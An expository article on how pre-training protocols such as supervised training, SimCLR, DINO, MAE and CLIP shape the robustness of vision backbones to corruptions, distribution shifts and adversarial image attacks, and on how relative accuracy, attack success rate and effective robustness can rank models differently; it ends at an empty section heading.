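# How pre-training affects the robustness of vision backbones, and how to compare pre-training protocols fairly

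## Pre-training protocols, shifts, attacks and the scores used to compare them

A vision backbone is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features. Another layer uses those features to classify the image, outline the objects in it or estimate how far away they are. Developers usually train a backbone once, on a large image collection, and then adapt it to many tasks. Training before the final task is called pre-training, and a published set of trained weights is called a checkpoint. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of 40 backbones, writes an image classifier as $f(x) = h(g(x))$, where $g$ is the backbone and $h$ is a linear layer followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities.

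A classifier can be accurate on images that resemble its training images and still fail on others. Snow, blur, an odd camera angle, a drawing in place of a photograph, or pixel changes too small for people to notice can each turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Robustness is the ability to keep predicting correctly under such changes. Backbones with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs can differ in robustness, and researchers disagree about why. Some credit the pre-training objective, while others credit the training images or adversarial training, which means training on deliberately perturbed images. The dispute is hard to settle because published checkpoints tend to differ in several of these ways at once, and often in size and architecture as well. The ranking of two models can also depend on the test and the score.

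Most backbones are either convolutional networks or vision transformers (ViTs). A convolutional network, such as the widely used ResNet-50, slides small filters over the pixel grid, so each layer combines values from neighbouring positions. A ViT cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and uses attention layers in which each patch's representation can draw on that of every other patch. Hybrid networks use both kinds of layer.

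### Pre-training protocols

A pre-training protocol consists of an objective, a data set and a sequence of stages. In supervised pre-training the network learns to predict class labels that people have assigned. The standard data set is ImageNet-1k, with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes; the full ImageNet collection, which goes by the names ImageNet-21k and ImageNet-22k, has 21,841 classes. For an image $x$ with correct class $y$, the network computes a score $z_c$ for each class $c$, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss

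$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x), y) = -\log p_y(x), \qquad p_c(x) = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}.$$

The loss is 0.11 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 when it gives 0.1. This loss does not reward the network for keeping information unless it helps separate the classes.

Self-supervised pre-training learns from images without labels. Contrastive learning is one form of it. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which makes two altered copies, or views, of each image by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The backbone and a small extra network, used only during pre-training, convert each view into a feature vector. Training pulls together the two vectors from the same image and pushes apart vectors from different images.

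The usual loss for this purpose is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, first stated for sequences such as speech. For one pair of views, and in a form equivalent to the definition in *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), it reads

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_0/\tau}}{e^{s_0/\tau} + e^{s_1/\tau} + \cdots + e^{s_K/\tau}}, \qquad s_i = s(u, v_i).$$

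The vectors $u$ and $v_0$ are the features of two views of the same image, and $v_1, \ldots, v_K$ are the negatives, which are feature vectors from other images. The function $s$ is cosine similarity, and the temperature $\tau$ is a small positive number that controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the negatives most similar to $u$. The loss is again a cross-entropy, with the $K+1$ candidates $v_0, \ldots, v_K$ as the classes and $v_0$ as the correct one. If the features carried no information, all similarities would be equal and the loss would be $\log(K+1)$. With SimCLR's largest batch, 8,192 images, each pair has 16,382 negatives, so the loss at chance level is about 9.7.

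The choice of alterations determines which changes in an image the features can be insensitive to. Chen and colleagues noticed that two crops of one photograph usually share a similar range of colours, so a network could match them by colour alone and learn little about objects. Distorting the colours removes that shortcut. Strengthening the distortion from the weakest to the standard setting raised the accuracy of a classifier on SimCLR's features from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered that of a supervised ResNet-50 from 77.0% to 75.7%. Good settings therefore differ between protocols, which makes their robustness harder to compare. For example, a contrastive backbone may be robust to blur because it was trained on blurred images, not because of its loss.

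Self-distillation drops the negatives. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, proposed the best-known version, DINO, which runs two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. The teacher receives two large crops of an image; the student receives those and several small ones. Each network outputs a probability distribution over a fixed number of dimensions that have no preassigned meaning, and the student's weights change so as to minimise

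$$H(P_t(x), P_s(x')) = -\sum_k P_t(x)^{(k)} \log P_s(x')^{(k)},$$

the cross-entropy between the teacher's output for one crop $x$ and the student's output for a different crop $x'$. A small crop of a dog's ear should thus produce the same output as the whole dog. The teacher never trains on its own account: after each step its weights become $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$, a slowly moving average of the student's, with $\lambda$ rising from 0.996 to 1. Two networks that only have to agree could settle on the same constant output for every image. DINO prevents this by subtracting a running mean from the teacher's output, so that no single dimension dominates, and by using a low temperature, so that the output does not become uniform.

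Masked reconstruction trains a network to predict hidden parts of an image instead of matching views of it. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the masked autoencoder (MAE), which removes a random 75% of an image's patches and passes only the rest through the backbone. A small second network, the decoder, takes the resulting features, along with placeholders for the missing patches, and predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared difference between predicted and true pixel values, computed on the missing patches only. The proportion removed is high because neighbouring patches are so alike that a network could fill small gaps by extending lines and textures. The decoder is discarded after pre-training.

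Multimodal pre-training uses images paired with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. An image encoder and a text encoder map a batch of $N$ pairs to image features $u_i$ and text features $v_i$, and the loss applies InfoNCE in both directions, from each image to the texts and from each text to the images:

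$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(s(u_i,v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s(u_i,v_j)/\tau)} + \log\frac{\exp(s(u_i,v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s(u_j,v_i)/\tau)}\right].$$

Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, so each image has one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. Captions can distinguish things that a fixed list of classes merges. For example, ImageNet-1k has a single label for all traffic and street signs. They suspected that this leads supervised networks to discard the differences between signs. On a benchmark of German traffic signs, a classifier using CLIP's features beat one using the features of the best ImageNet model by 14.7 points.

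The remaining protocols combine or modify these. Multistep pre-training runs two or more labelled stages, for example ImageNet-22k and then ImageNet-1k. Fusion pre-training starts with CLIP-style training and then adds one or more labelled stages. Robust pre-training uses images that an attack has perturbed to increase the training loss. Published checkpoints cover these categories unevenly. Of the 40 backbones in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, 20 are supervised, 6 multistep, 5 robust, 4 self-supervised, 3 multimodal and 2 fusion.

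Pre-training methods are also getting harder to categorise. The backbones in *SigLIP 2* (2025) are trained with an image-text loss and a captioning task, with self-distillation and masked prediction added in the last 20% of training, so they are both multimodal and self-supervised. Self-supervised training also depends on people more than its name implies. Lao (2026), in *Position*, points out that unlabelled images still reflect the choices of the people who took and collected them. Photographers centre their subjects, and an image search for "cup" returns mostly cups with the handle to the right. Two backbones trained with the same objective may therefore have had quite different human guidance.

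### Three ways to use a backbone

A user who wants to classify images with a finished backbone can train nothing, train one layer or train everything.

Zero-shot classification requires no training but needs a text encoder, so it works for CLIP and its relatives but not for DINO or MAE on their own. The user inserts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder converts each sentence into a feature vector. The prediction for an image is the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's features. The template supplies context that a bare word lacks ("boxer" can be a dog or an athlete), and it raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points. Averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5 points. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50 without training on any of ImageNet's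 labelled images.

In linear probing, the user freezes the backbone $g$ and trains only the final layer $h$ on labelled examples. Full fine-tuning trains both $g$ and $h$. Fine-tuning usually gives higher accuracy, but it alters the features that pre-training produced. Radford and colleagues preferred linear probes for evaluating pre-training because fine-tuning can compensate for poor features and so hide them. Frozen backbones also have uses beyond evaluating pre-training. *DINOv3* (2025) reports most of its results with a frozen 7-billion-parameter backbone and finds fine-tuning unnecessary for strong performance.

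The method of adaptation can reverse a comparison. He and colleagues' MAE, using the large ViT-L, scored 73.5% on ImageNet with a linear probe and 84.9% after fine-tuning. DINO reached 77.0% with a linear probe on ViT-S, which has 21 million parameters, far fewer than ViT-L. MAE therefore looks much weaker if judged by linear probes alone. He and colleagues attribute much of its low linear-probe score to its last layers, which specialise in reconstructing pixels. Deepening the decoder from one block to eight, so that it does some of that reconstruction instead, raised the linear-probe score from 65.5% to 73.5% and barely changed the fine-tuned score.

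Robustness also depends on how the backbone is adapted. When Radford and colleagues replaced CLIP's zero-shot classifier with a linear one trained on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, while average accuracy over seven other test sets of natural images fell slightly. Both classifiers used the same backbone, so neither result alone describes CLIP's robustness.

### Corruptions, shifts and attacks

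A distribution shift is any difference between the images used to develop a model and the images it is later applied to. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) distinguish synthetic shifts, which researchers create by modifying existing test images, from natural shifts, which consist of unmodified images from another source. They found that, across 204 ImageNet models, robustness to synthetic shifts was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts.

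Common corruptions are the main synthetic shifts that involve no adversary. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of degradation at five levels of severity to the ImageNet test images. The degradations include several kinds of noise and blur, simulated snow and fog, contrast changes and JPEG compression. The benchmark's rules forbid training on any of the 75 combinations, because it is meant to test how models respond to degradations they have not seen. The original score divides a model's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and averages the results. Many later studies report accuracy instead.

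Natural shifts range from slight to drastic. Researchers built ImageNet-V2 by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure, which gave them about 10,000 new photographs from the same website and period (*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, 2022). ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet. ImageNet-R contains "renditions" of some ImageNet classes, such as paintings, sculptures and cartoons, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches. When a shifted set covers only some classes, Taori and colleagues also restrict the original test set to those classes, because otherwise a change in task difficulty would look like a loss of robustness.

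A model can fail under a distribution shift even when its training set included every kind of image it is tested on. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) gives the example of a training set in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors. The background is spuriously correlated with the label, meaning that it predicts the animal in this data set but has nothing to do with what makes an animal a cat. A network that relies on the background will misclassify many images once the proportions reverse, although it has trained on outdoor cats and indoor dogs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this an in-support shift. If a model trained only on daytime photographs is tested on night-time ones, the shift is out-of-support, and the model has to extrapolate. We cannot tell from a single accuracy figure which of these problems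 caused the errors.

Adversarial attacks search for the change that does the most damage. To keep the change small, researchers bound its size in an $\ell_p$ norm. The attacker may choose any image $x'$ in the ball

$$\mathbb{B}(x, \epsilon, p) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon\}$$

around the original image $x$. For $p = \infty$ the norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the common bound $\epsilon = 4/255$ allows each colour value to move by at most 4 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For $p = 2$ it is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and for $p = 1$ the sum of all absolute changes. A bound of 2.0 in the $\ell_2$ norm lets the attacker alter a few pixels a good deal, which the $\ell_\infty$ bound forbids. Resistance to one type of attack therefore does not guarantee resistance to the others.

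The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from $x'_0 = x$, it repeats the update

$$x'_{k+1} = \Pi_{\mathbb{B}(x,\epsilon,p)}\left(x'_k + \delta\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x'_k), y)\right)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would increase the loss. PGD moves each value by a step $\delta$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ returns the result to the ball if it has left. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, this means clipping each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original. PGD changes only the image, not the weights that ordinary training adjusts to lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, and *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) describes PGD as its multi-step variant.

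Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because an attack can miss harmful images that exist in the ball. A badly tuned attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is. AutoAttack, from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), reduces this risk by combining four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adapt their step size and use different loss functions. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, which helps against models whose gradients are uninformative. An image counts towards accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Weaker attacks do not always change the conclusions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) used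 FGSM and PGD in a survey of 326 models, and a check with AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions.

### Four scores

Let $\mathrm{acc}_1$, the reference accuracy, be a model's accuracy on the unshifted test set, and let $\mathrm{acc}_2$, the raw accuracy, be its accuracy under a shift or attack. Raw accuracy is the accuracy a user experiences, but it mixes robustness with general skill, since a model that is better overall will usually also be better under a shift or attack.

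Relative accuracy divides by the reference:

$$\mathrm{rel} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}_2}{\mathrm{acc}_1}.$$

Hesse and colleagues score all three of their robustness dimensions in this way, but with different numerators. For corruptions, the numerator is mean accuracy on ImageNet-C. For attacks, it is the geometric mean of the accuracies under FGSM and PGD, which falls sharply if either accuracy is low. Accuracies of 25% and 1%, for example, have an arithmetic mean of 13% but a geometric mean of only 5%. The score for other image domains combines ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and three sets of stylised images, edge drawings and silhouettes. It includes neither ImageNet-V2 nor ObjectNet, so it mostly measures tolerance of changes in style.

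The attack success rate counts only the images that the model classified correctly to begin with:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\#\{x : f(x) = y \text{ and } f(x') \ne y\}}{\#\{x : f(x) = y\}}.$$

If the perturbation never turns a wrong prediction into a right one, then $\mathrm{ASR} = 1 - \mathrm{rel}$ and the two scores contain the same information. Random noise can correct a few errors, which makes the equality slightly inexact. ASR has no meaning for natural shifts, because a sketch in ImageNet-Sketch is not an altered version of a specific test photograph.

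Effective robustness compares a model with what its reference accuracy would lead one to expect. Taori and colleagues introduced it after observing that standard ImageNet models, when plotted by accuracy on the original and on a shifted test set, fall close to a single line. They fitted a baseline function $\beta$ to models without any special robustness measure and defined

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

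A model on the line has $\rho = 0$. The line is straight only after a change of scale, because accuracy cannot go below 0 or above 1. As Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write it out, the baseline is

$$\beta(x) = \mathrm{expit}(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x},$$

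where expit is the inverse of logit, and linear regression on the transformed accuracies gives $w$ and $b$. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, used the probit scale instead, which replaces logit by $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution; the two scales behave much alike.

Miller and colleagues found that the line accounted for 99.6% of the variance across 219 models on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, changing a model's size, regularisation, amount of training data or length of training moved it along the line but not off it. These results are a strong reason to treat the line as the baseline, but it does not hold everywhere. On tumour images from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% reference accuracy scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues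 (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data together with irrelevant features can even reverse the slope, so that models that do better on the reference set do worse under shift. Where the line fits poorly, $\rho$ has no clear interpretation. The value of $\rho$ also depends on the choice of reference test set, so Shi and colleagues fit the baseline to several when models have different training data.

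High effective robustness can come with poor accuracy. Taori and colleagues tested adversarially trained models on video frames, counting the worst prediction among neighbouring frames, and in one data set found an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Yet the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than without adversarial training. Taori and colleagues call the change in $\mathrm{acc}_2$ caused by an intervention "relative robustness". It is a difference between two models, unlike relative accuracy, which is a ratio within one model.

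The scores can disagree, as in this invented example. Under some shift, model A's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% and model B's falls from 70% to 56%. Given their reference accuracies, the baseline predicts 60% for A and 48% for B. A is more accurate under the shift, but B loses fewer points and exceeds the baseline's prediction by 8 points.

| | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference accuracy | 80% | 70% | A |
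| Raw accuracy under shift | 60% | 56% | A |
| Relative accuracy | 0.75 | 0.80 | B |
| Baseline prediction | 60% | 48% | |
| Effective robustness | 0 | +8 points | B |

If the shift were an attack that never turned a wrong prediction into a right one, its success rate would be 25% against A and 20% against B, which again favours B. Someone deploying one of the two models under this shift should still choose A, because it makes fewer mistakes. Someone asking whether B's pre-training improved robustness beyond its effect on accuracy would look at the 8 points.

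Relative accuracy and effective robustness agree here, but they can disagree. The two baseline predictions lie on a logit line with $w \approx 0.90$ and $b \approx -0.84$, which predicts about 76% for a model with 90% reference accuracy. A model that matched this prediction would have an effective robustness of zero, but its relative accuracy would be 0.84, higher than B's. Dividing by reference accuracy does not remove the advantage of more accurate models, so a survey that ranks protocols by relative accuracy can still favour the one with the most accurate checkpoints.

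## How published backbones differ by protocol

In one of the largest comparisons of published backbones, Hesse and colleagues tested 326 checkpoints on ImageNet-1k classification and gave each nine scores: reference accuracy; relative accuracy under attack, corruption and domain change; calibration error; class balance; object focus; shape bias; and number of parameters. Class balance is high when a model is about equally accurate, and equally confident, on every class. Object focus is high when accuracy hardly depends on whether the background fits the object's class. None of these tests requires fine-tuning, which made a survey of this size practical.

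Hesse and colleagues compare protocols only on architectures available under both, because some architectures are common under one protocol and rare under another, which would make an average over all checkpoints misleading. This leaves 24 pairs for vision-language models, their term for backbones with multimodal pre-training. Each pair matches a zero-shot classifier such as CLIP or SigLIP with a model that has the same image architecture but ordinary supervised training. Some supervised checkpoints appear in more than one pair. For example, the supervised ViT-B/16 is paired with several CLIP models that differ in their training data, so any peculiarity of that checkpoint counts several times.

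| Average over 24 pairs | Supervised | Vision-language |
|---|---|---|
| Reference accuracy | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Relative accuracy under attack | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Relative accuracy under corruption | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Relative accuracy under domain change | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy under attack (estimate) | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Accuracy under corruption (estimate) | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy under domain change (estimate) | 0.45 | 0.74 |
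| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.0044 | 0.0337 |
| Class balance | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Object focus | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Shape bias | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Parameters, in millions | 152 | 275 |

Each estimate is the average relative accuracy multiplied by the average reference accuracy. The estimates are rough, because a product of averages generally differs from an average of products, but they are closer than the relative scores to what a user would experience. Vision-language models lead by about 29 points on sketches, renditions and similar images. They trail by about 6 points on corrupted images, mostly because they start from a lower reference accuracy, since the relative scores are nearly equal. The parameter counts include the text encoder, so they do not show that the image encoders are larger.

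Relative accuracy can reach or exceed 1.00 under domain change because the domain-change score uses entirely different images from the reference score, and a model can find those easier. Under corruption or attack, the numerator comes from damaged copies of the reference images, which are rarely easier to classify. CLIP's ViT-B/32 has a reference accuracy of 63% and a relative accuracy of 1.12 under domain change, so it classifies about 71% of the domain-change images correctly. Hesse and colleagues also divide by accuracy on all 1,000 classes, although ImageNet-R covers only some of them. This can raise the ratio for both groups, so it does not explain the gap between them. The lower reference accuracy of the vision-language models does not explain much of the gap either, since an accuracy of 74% under domain change would still give a ratio of 0.91 with a reference accuracy of 81%.

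The results under adversarial attack are less clear. Hesse and colleagues used FGSM and ten steps of PGD with a bound of 8/255. Supervised models scored 0.18 and the other group 0.10, a difference that meets only their loosest criterion for significance, $p < 0.2$. With AutoAttack, the scores drop to 0.09 and 0.01, and the difference is significant at the 5% level. Neither group is very robust to these attacks.

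The vision-language models also differ widely from one another. Most keep 62% to 80% of their accuracy under corruption, but CLIP's ResNet-101 keeps only 4%, and three small MobileCLIP models keep 15% to 19%. Without these four, the vision-language average would be about 0.69 instead of 0.60. This does not establish an advantage for CLIP, because the four models' supervised counterparts would have to be removed too, but the near-tie under corruption clearly depends on a few checkpoints. CLIP's ResNet-50 keeps 45%. Radford and colleagues trained it on the same image-text pairs as the ResNet-101, so the protocol cannot explain the difference.

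### Where CLIP does better and worse

*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024) is an earlier and much smaller comparison, but it has the advantage of testing each protocol with each architecture. It compares supervised and CLIP versions of a ViT-B/16 and a ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network with a modern design. All four image encoders have 87 to 89 million parameters. The supervised versions were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, and both reach 85.5% reference accuracy. The CLIP versions were trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs, and reach 67.0% (ViT) and 66.3% (ConvNeXt) zero-shot.

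The supervised networks were more accurate on most of the seven ImageNet variants in the study, including ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-C. CLIP was more accurate on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, although it started more than 18 points behind. As in the later survey, CLIP's advantage appears when the style of the images changes. There is little evidence in these data sets that CLIP tolerates altered photographs in general.

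Enlarging the image reduced accuracy more for CLIP models than for supervised ones. Vishniakov and colleagues resized each test photograph and kept only the centre. At three times the normal scale, the supervised ConvNeXt kept 80% of its reference accuracy and the supervised ViT kept 64%, while the CLIP versions kept 50% and 54%. The largest CLIP models they tested kept 72% and 59%, still less than supervised networks of the same architecture and size class.

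To find out which photographs cause mistakes, they used ImageNet-X, a set of human annotations that record how an ImageNet photograph departs from the usual appearance of its class, for example in pose, colour, texture or lighting. For each such factor they computed

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1 - \mathrm{acc}(\text{factor})}{1 - \mathrm{acc}(\text{overall})}.$$

A ratio of 1.5 means errors are 50% more frequent on images with a given factor than on ImageNet as a whole. The average ratio was 1.45 for the supervised ViT and 1.19 for the CLIP ViT, compared with 1.43 for the supervised ConvNeXt and 1.23 for the CLIP ConvNeXt. Unusual texture was the hardest factor for all four models.

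The ratio favours inaccurate models, so CLIP's lower ratio is not a clear win. A model that is wrong on 33% of all images cannot exceed a ratio of 3, while one that is wrong on 14.5% can reach almost 7. Multiplying each model's average ratio by its overall error rate gives an error rate on images with an annotated factor of roughly 39% for the CLIP ViT and 21% for the supervised ViT. CLIP's errors are spread more evenly over easy and hard photographs, but it makes more errors on both.

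*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing models at equal overall accuracy. The study covers 84 zero-shot CLIP models, 44 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, and 127 other ImageNet models, tested on ten of the ImageNet-X factors. For each factor, it plots accuracy on the affected images against accuracy on all of ImageNet-X, with both axes on the probit scale. As with effective robustness, a group of models counts as more robust to a factor if it lies above the trend of the others.

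Zero-shot CLIP models lie above the trend for six factors: subcategory, colour, shape, texture, and objects that appear larger or smaller than usual. They lie below it for unusual poses and partial views, and close to it for unusual backgrounds. Both studies therefore find that CLIP is relatively robust to atypical shapes and textures. The weakness on pose matters in practice because robots and handheld cameras often view objects from odd angles. A high score on sketches would not reveal this weakness.

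In these plots, the source of the training data changed the pattern of errors. CLIP models trained on LAION lie higher for unusual shapes, and lower for pose and background, than those trained on OpenAI's original 400 million pairs. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs all follow the same trend, and the number of pairs mainly affects where they fall along it.

Tu and colleagues also tested corruptions that depend on scene depth, such as fog that thickens with distance. Among CLIP models trained on LAION, accuracy under these corruptions rose more steeply with reference accuracy for convolutional encoders than for ViTs, and the difference grew with the severity of the corruption. Knowing that a backbone was trained with CLIP is therefore not enough to predict how it will respond to these corruptions.

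### Confidence and the use of shape

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. Among predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts $N$ predictions into $B$ bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|,$$

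where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. Hesse and colleagues take the geometric mean of ECE and a variant computed class by class. On this score the vision-language models are almost eight times worse than their supervised counterparts. Poor calibration matters for robustness because many systems pass doubtful cases to a person or a second model, and an overconfident classifier will not flag its mistakes.

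CLIP models are not always worse calibrated than supervised ones. In the comparison by Vishniakov and colleagues, the base-sized CLIP models were overconfident, with an ECE of 0.073 and 0.085 on ImageNet against 0.043 and 0.025 for supervised models. Larger CLIP models, trained on 2 billion LAION pairs, had an ECE between 0.017 and 0.031 and were better calibrated than supervised models of the same architecture and size class. On ImageNet-R, however, the larger CLIP models were still worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.080 to 0.098 against 0.022 to 0.037 for the supervised models.

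Temperature scaling can also remove much of the difference after training. It divides all of a model's class scores by one number, chosen on held-out images, before the softmax, which changes the confidence but never the predicted class. Tu and colleagues chose the number on half of the ImageNet test images. Before the adjustment, some CLIP models, particularly those trained on only 80 million pairs, were worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet models. Afterwards, zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than the other groups, and the improvement carried over to shifted test sets. The calibration score of an unadjusted checkpoint therefore depends heavily on one number that the user can change in minutes.

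Shape bias measures how much a model relies on shape rather than texture. Researchers test it with images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. It is the share of shape matches among all predictions that match either the shape or the texture. In the survey by Hesse and colleagues, shape bias averages 0.56 for vision-language models and 0.35 for their counterparts. Reliance on shape should help with sketches and silhouettes, which lack the usual texture. Shape bias and relative accuracy under domain change have a rank correlation of 0.62 across all 326 checkpoints, but varied training images could also produce this correlation by raising both scores separately.

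How much CLIP training raises shape bias depends on the architecture and the model's size. Vishniakov and colleagues found that it raised the shape bias of the base-sized ConvNeXt from 33% to 46% and that of the base-sized ViT from 40% to 46%. Among the largest models, the ConvNeXt's shape bias was 41% without CLIP training and 67% with it, while the ViT's was nearly the same, at 57% and 59%. Larger CLIP models do not always rely more on shape. Tu and colleagues found a shape bias of 0.54 for a ViT-L/14 and 0.63 for the smaller ViT-B/32, both trained on 80 million LAION pairs. These two networks also cut images into patches of different sizes, which could affect how much they rely on texture.

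A backbone's shape bias also depends on how it is fine-tuned. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, its shape bias fell from 0.575 to 0.401, but it fell only to 0.561 when they used a contrastive loss between the same images and class descriptions. The ImageNet images alone therefore did not cause the larger drop. This result is consistent with the idea that matching images to text helps a model use shape, but because the experiment varied only fine-tuning, it does not show how CLIP acquired its shape bias during pre-training.

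### How far features move under everyday edits

All the results so far depend on an output layer or a set of class descriptions. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured the features directly. They tested four CLIP backbones and two DINOv2 backbones. Meta trained DINOv2, the successor of DINO, on 142 million images without labels. The study used nine kinds of edit: JPEG compression, brightness changes, contrast changes, defocus blur, glass blur, elastic distortion, fog, frost and Gaussian noise. Each was applied at five evenly spaced strengths within a realistic range, such as JPEG quality from 30 to 70.

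For every image and edit, they collected the feature vectors of the different versions, scaled them to length 1, and computed the radius of the smallest ball that contains them all:

$$R(x) = \min_{c}\,\max_{k}\,\bigl\|g(P(x,k)) - c\bigr\|_2 .$$

Here $P(x,k)$ is image $x$ after an edit of strength $k$, with the unedited image included, and $c$ is the centre of the ball. Liu and colleagues call this measure the DivergenceRadius. It is 0 if the edit leaves the features unchanged and 1 if the vectors spread evenly around the origin. Measuring the largest angle between two versions would be simpler but would miss some cases of complete scatter. For example, three vectors at 120 degrees to one another cancel out, but a score based on their cosine similarity is 0.75 instead of the maximum of 1.

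The fairest comparison in the study is between CLIP's ViT-L/14 and DINOv2's ViT-L/14, which have the same architecture and about 304 million parameters each. DINOv2's features moved less under JPEG compression, brightness, contrast, fog, Gaussian noise and glass blur, while CLIP's moved less under defocus blur, elastic distortion and frost. On ImageNet, the average radius under JPEG compression was 0.038 for DINOv2 and 0.084 for CLIP, and under defocus blur it was 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP. For a single image, a radius of 0.084 means that the features of any two versions are at most about 10 degrees apart, and a radius of 0.146 means at most about 17 degrees.

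Size had opposite effects in the two families. CLIP's ViT-L/14 moved more than its smaller ViT-B/16 under every edit and on all three data sets, but DINOv2's ViT-g/14, with 1.1 billion parameters, moved less than its smaller ViT-L/14. Within CLIP, ViTs moved less than ResNets of roughly similar size.

But larger movements do not necessarily cause more errors. In the survey by Hesse and colleagues, CLIP's ViT-L/14 kept 76% of its accuracy on ImageNet-C and CLIP's ViT-B/16 only 64%, although the larger model's features are less stable. This is possibly because the larger model places different classes further apart, so the same movement crosses fewer class boundaries. The radius is more useful for comparing edits within one model. Across the nine edits, the average radius had a correlation of about 0.9 with the loss of ImageNet accuracy, both for CLIP's ViT-L/14 and for DINOv2's ViT-g/14.

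The study's accuracy figures also come from those two models. Zero-shot CLIP fell from 68.4% on unedited ImageNet photographs to 59.0% under glass blur, its worst case. DINOv2 with a trained linear layer fell from 86.6% to 82.2% under defocus blur. Averaged over all nine edits, CLIP lost 4.5 points and DINOv2 lost 1.9. On Food101, a set of food photographs where the two models' accuracies before editing were only about 2 points apart, CLIP lost an average of 6.1 points and DINOv2 lost 4.8. DINOv2's apparent advantage thus depends a good deal on the data set, and its backbone in this comparison has almost four times as many parameters as CLIP's.

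A short round of extra training can also change a backbone's stability. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 on 20,000 ImageNet photographs, using one loss term that pulls the features of a compressed image towards those of the original and another that keeps the original's features where they were before fine-tuning. The average radius under JPEG compression fell to about 0.06, and zero-shot accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Part of the difference between CLIP and DINOv2 could therefore come from the edits applied to each network's training images, regardless of the training objective.

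### Training data, size and output layers

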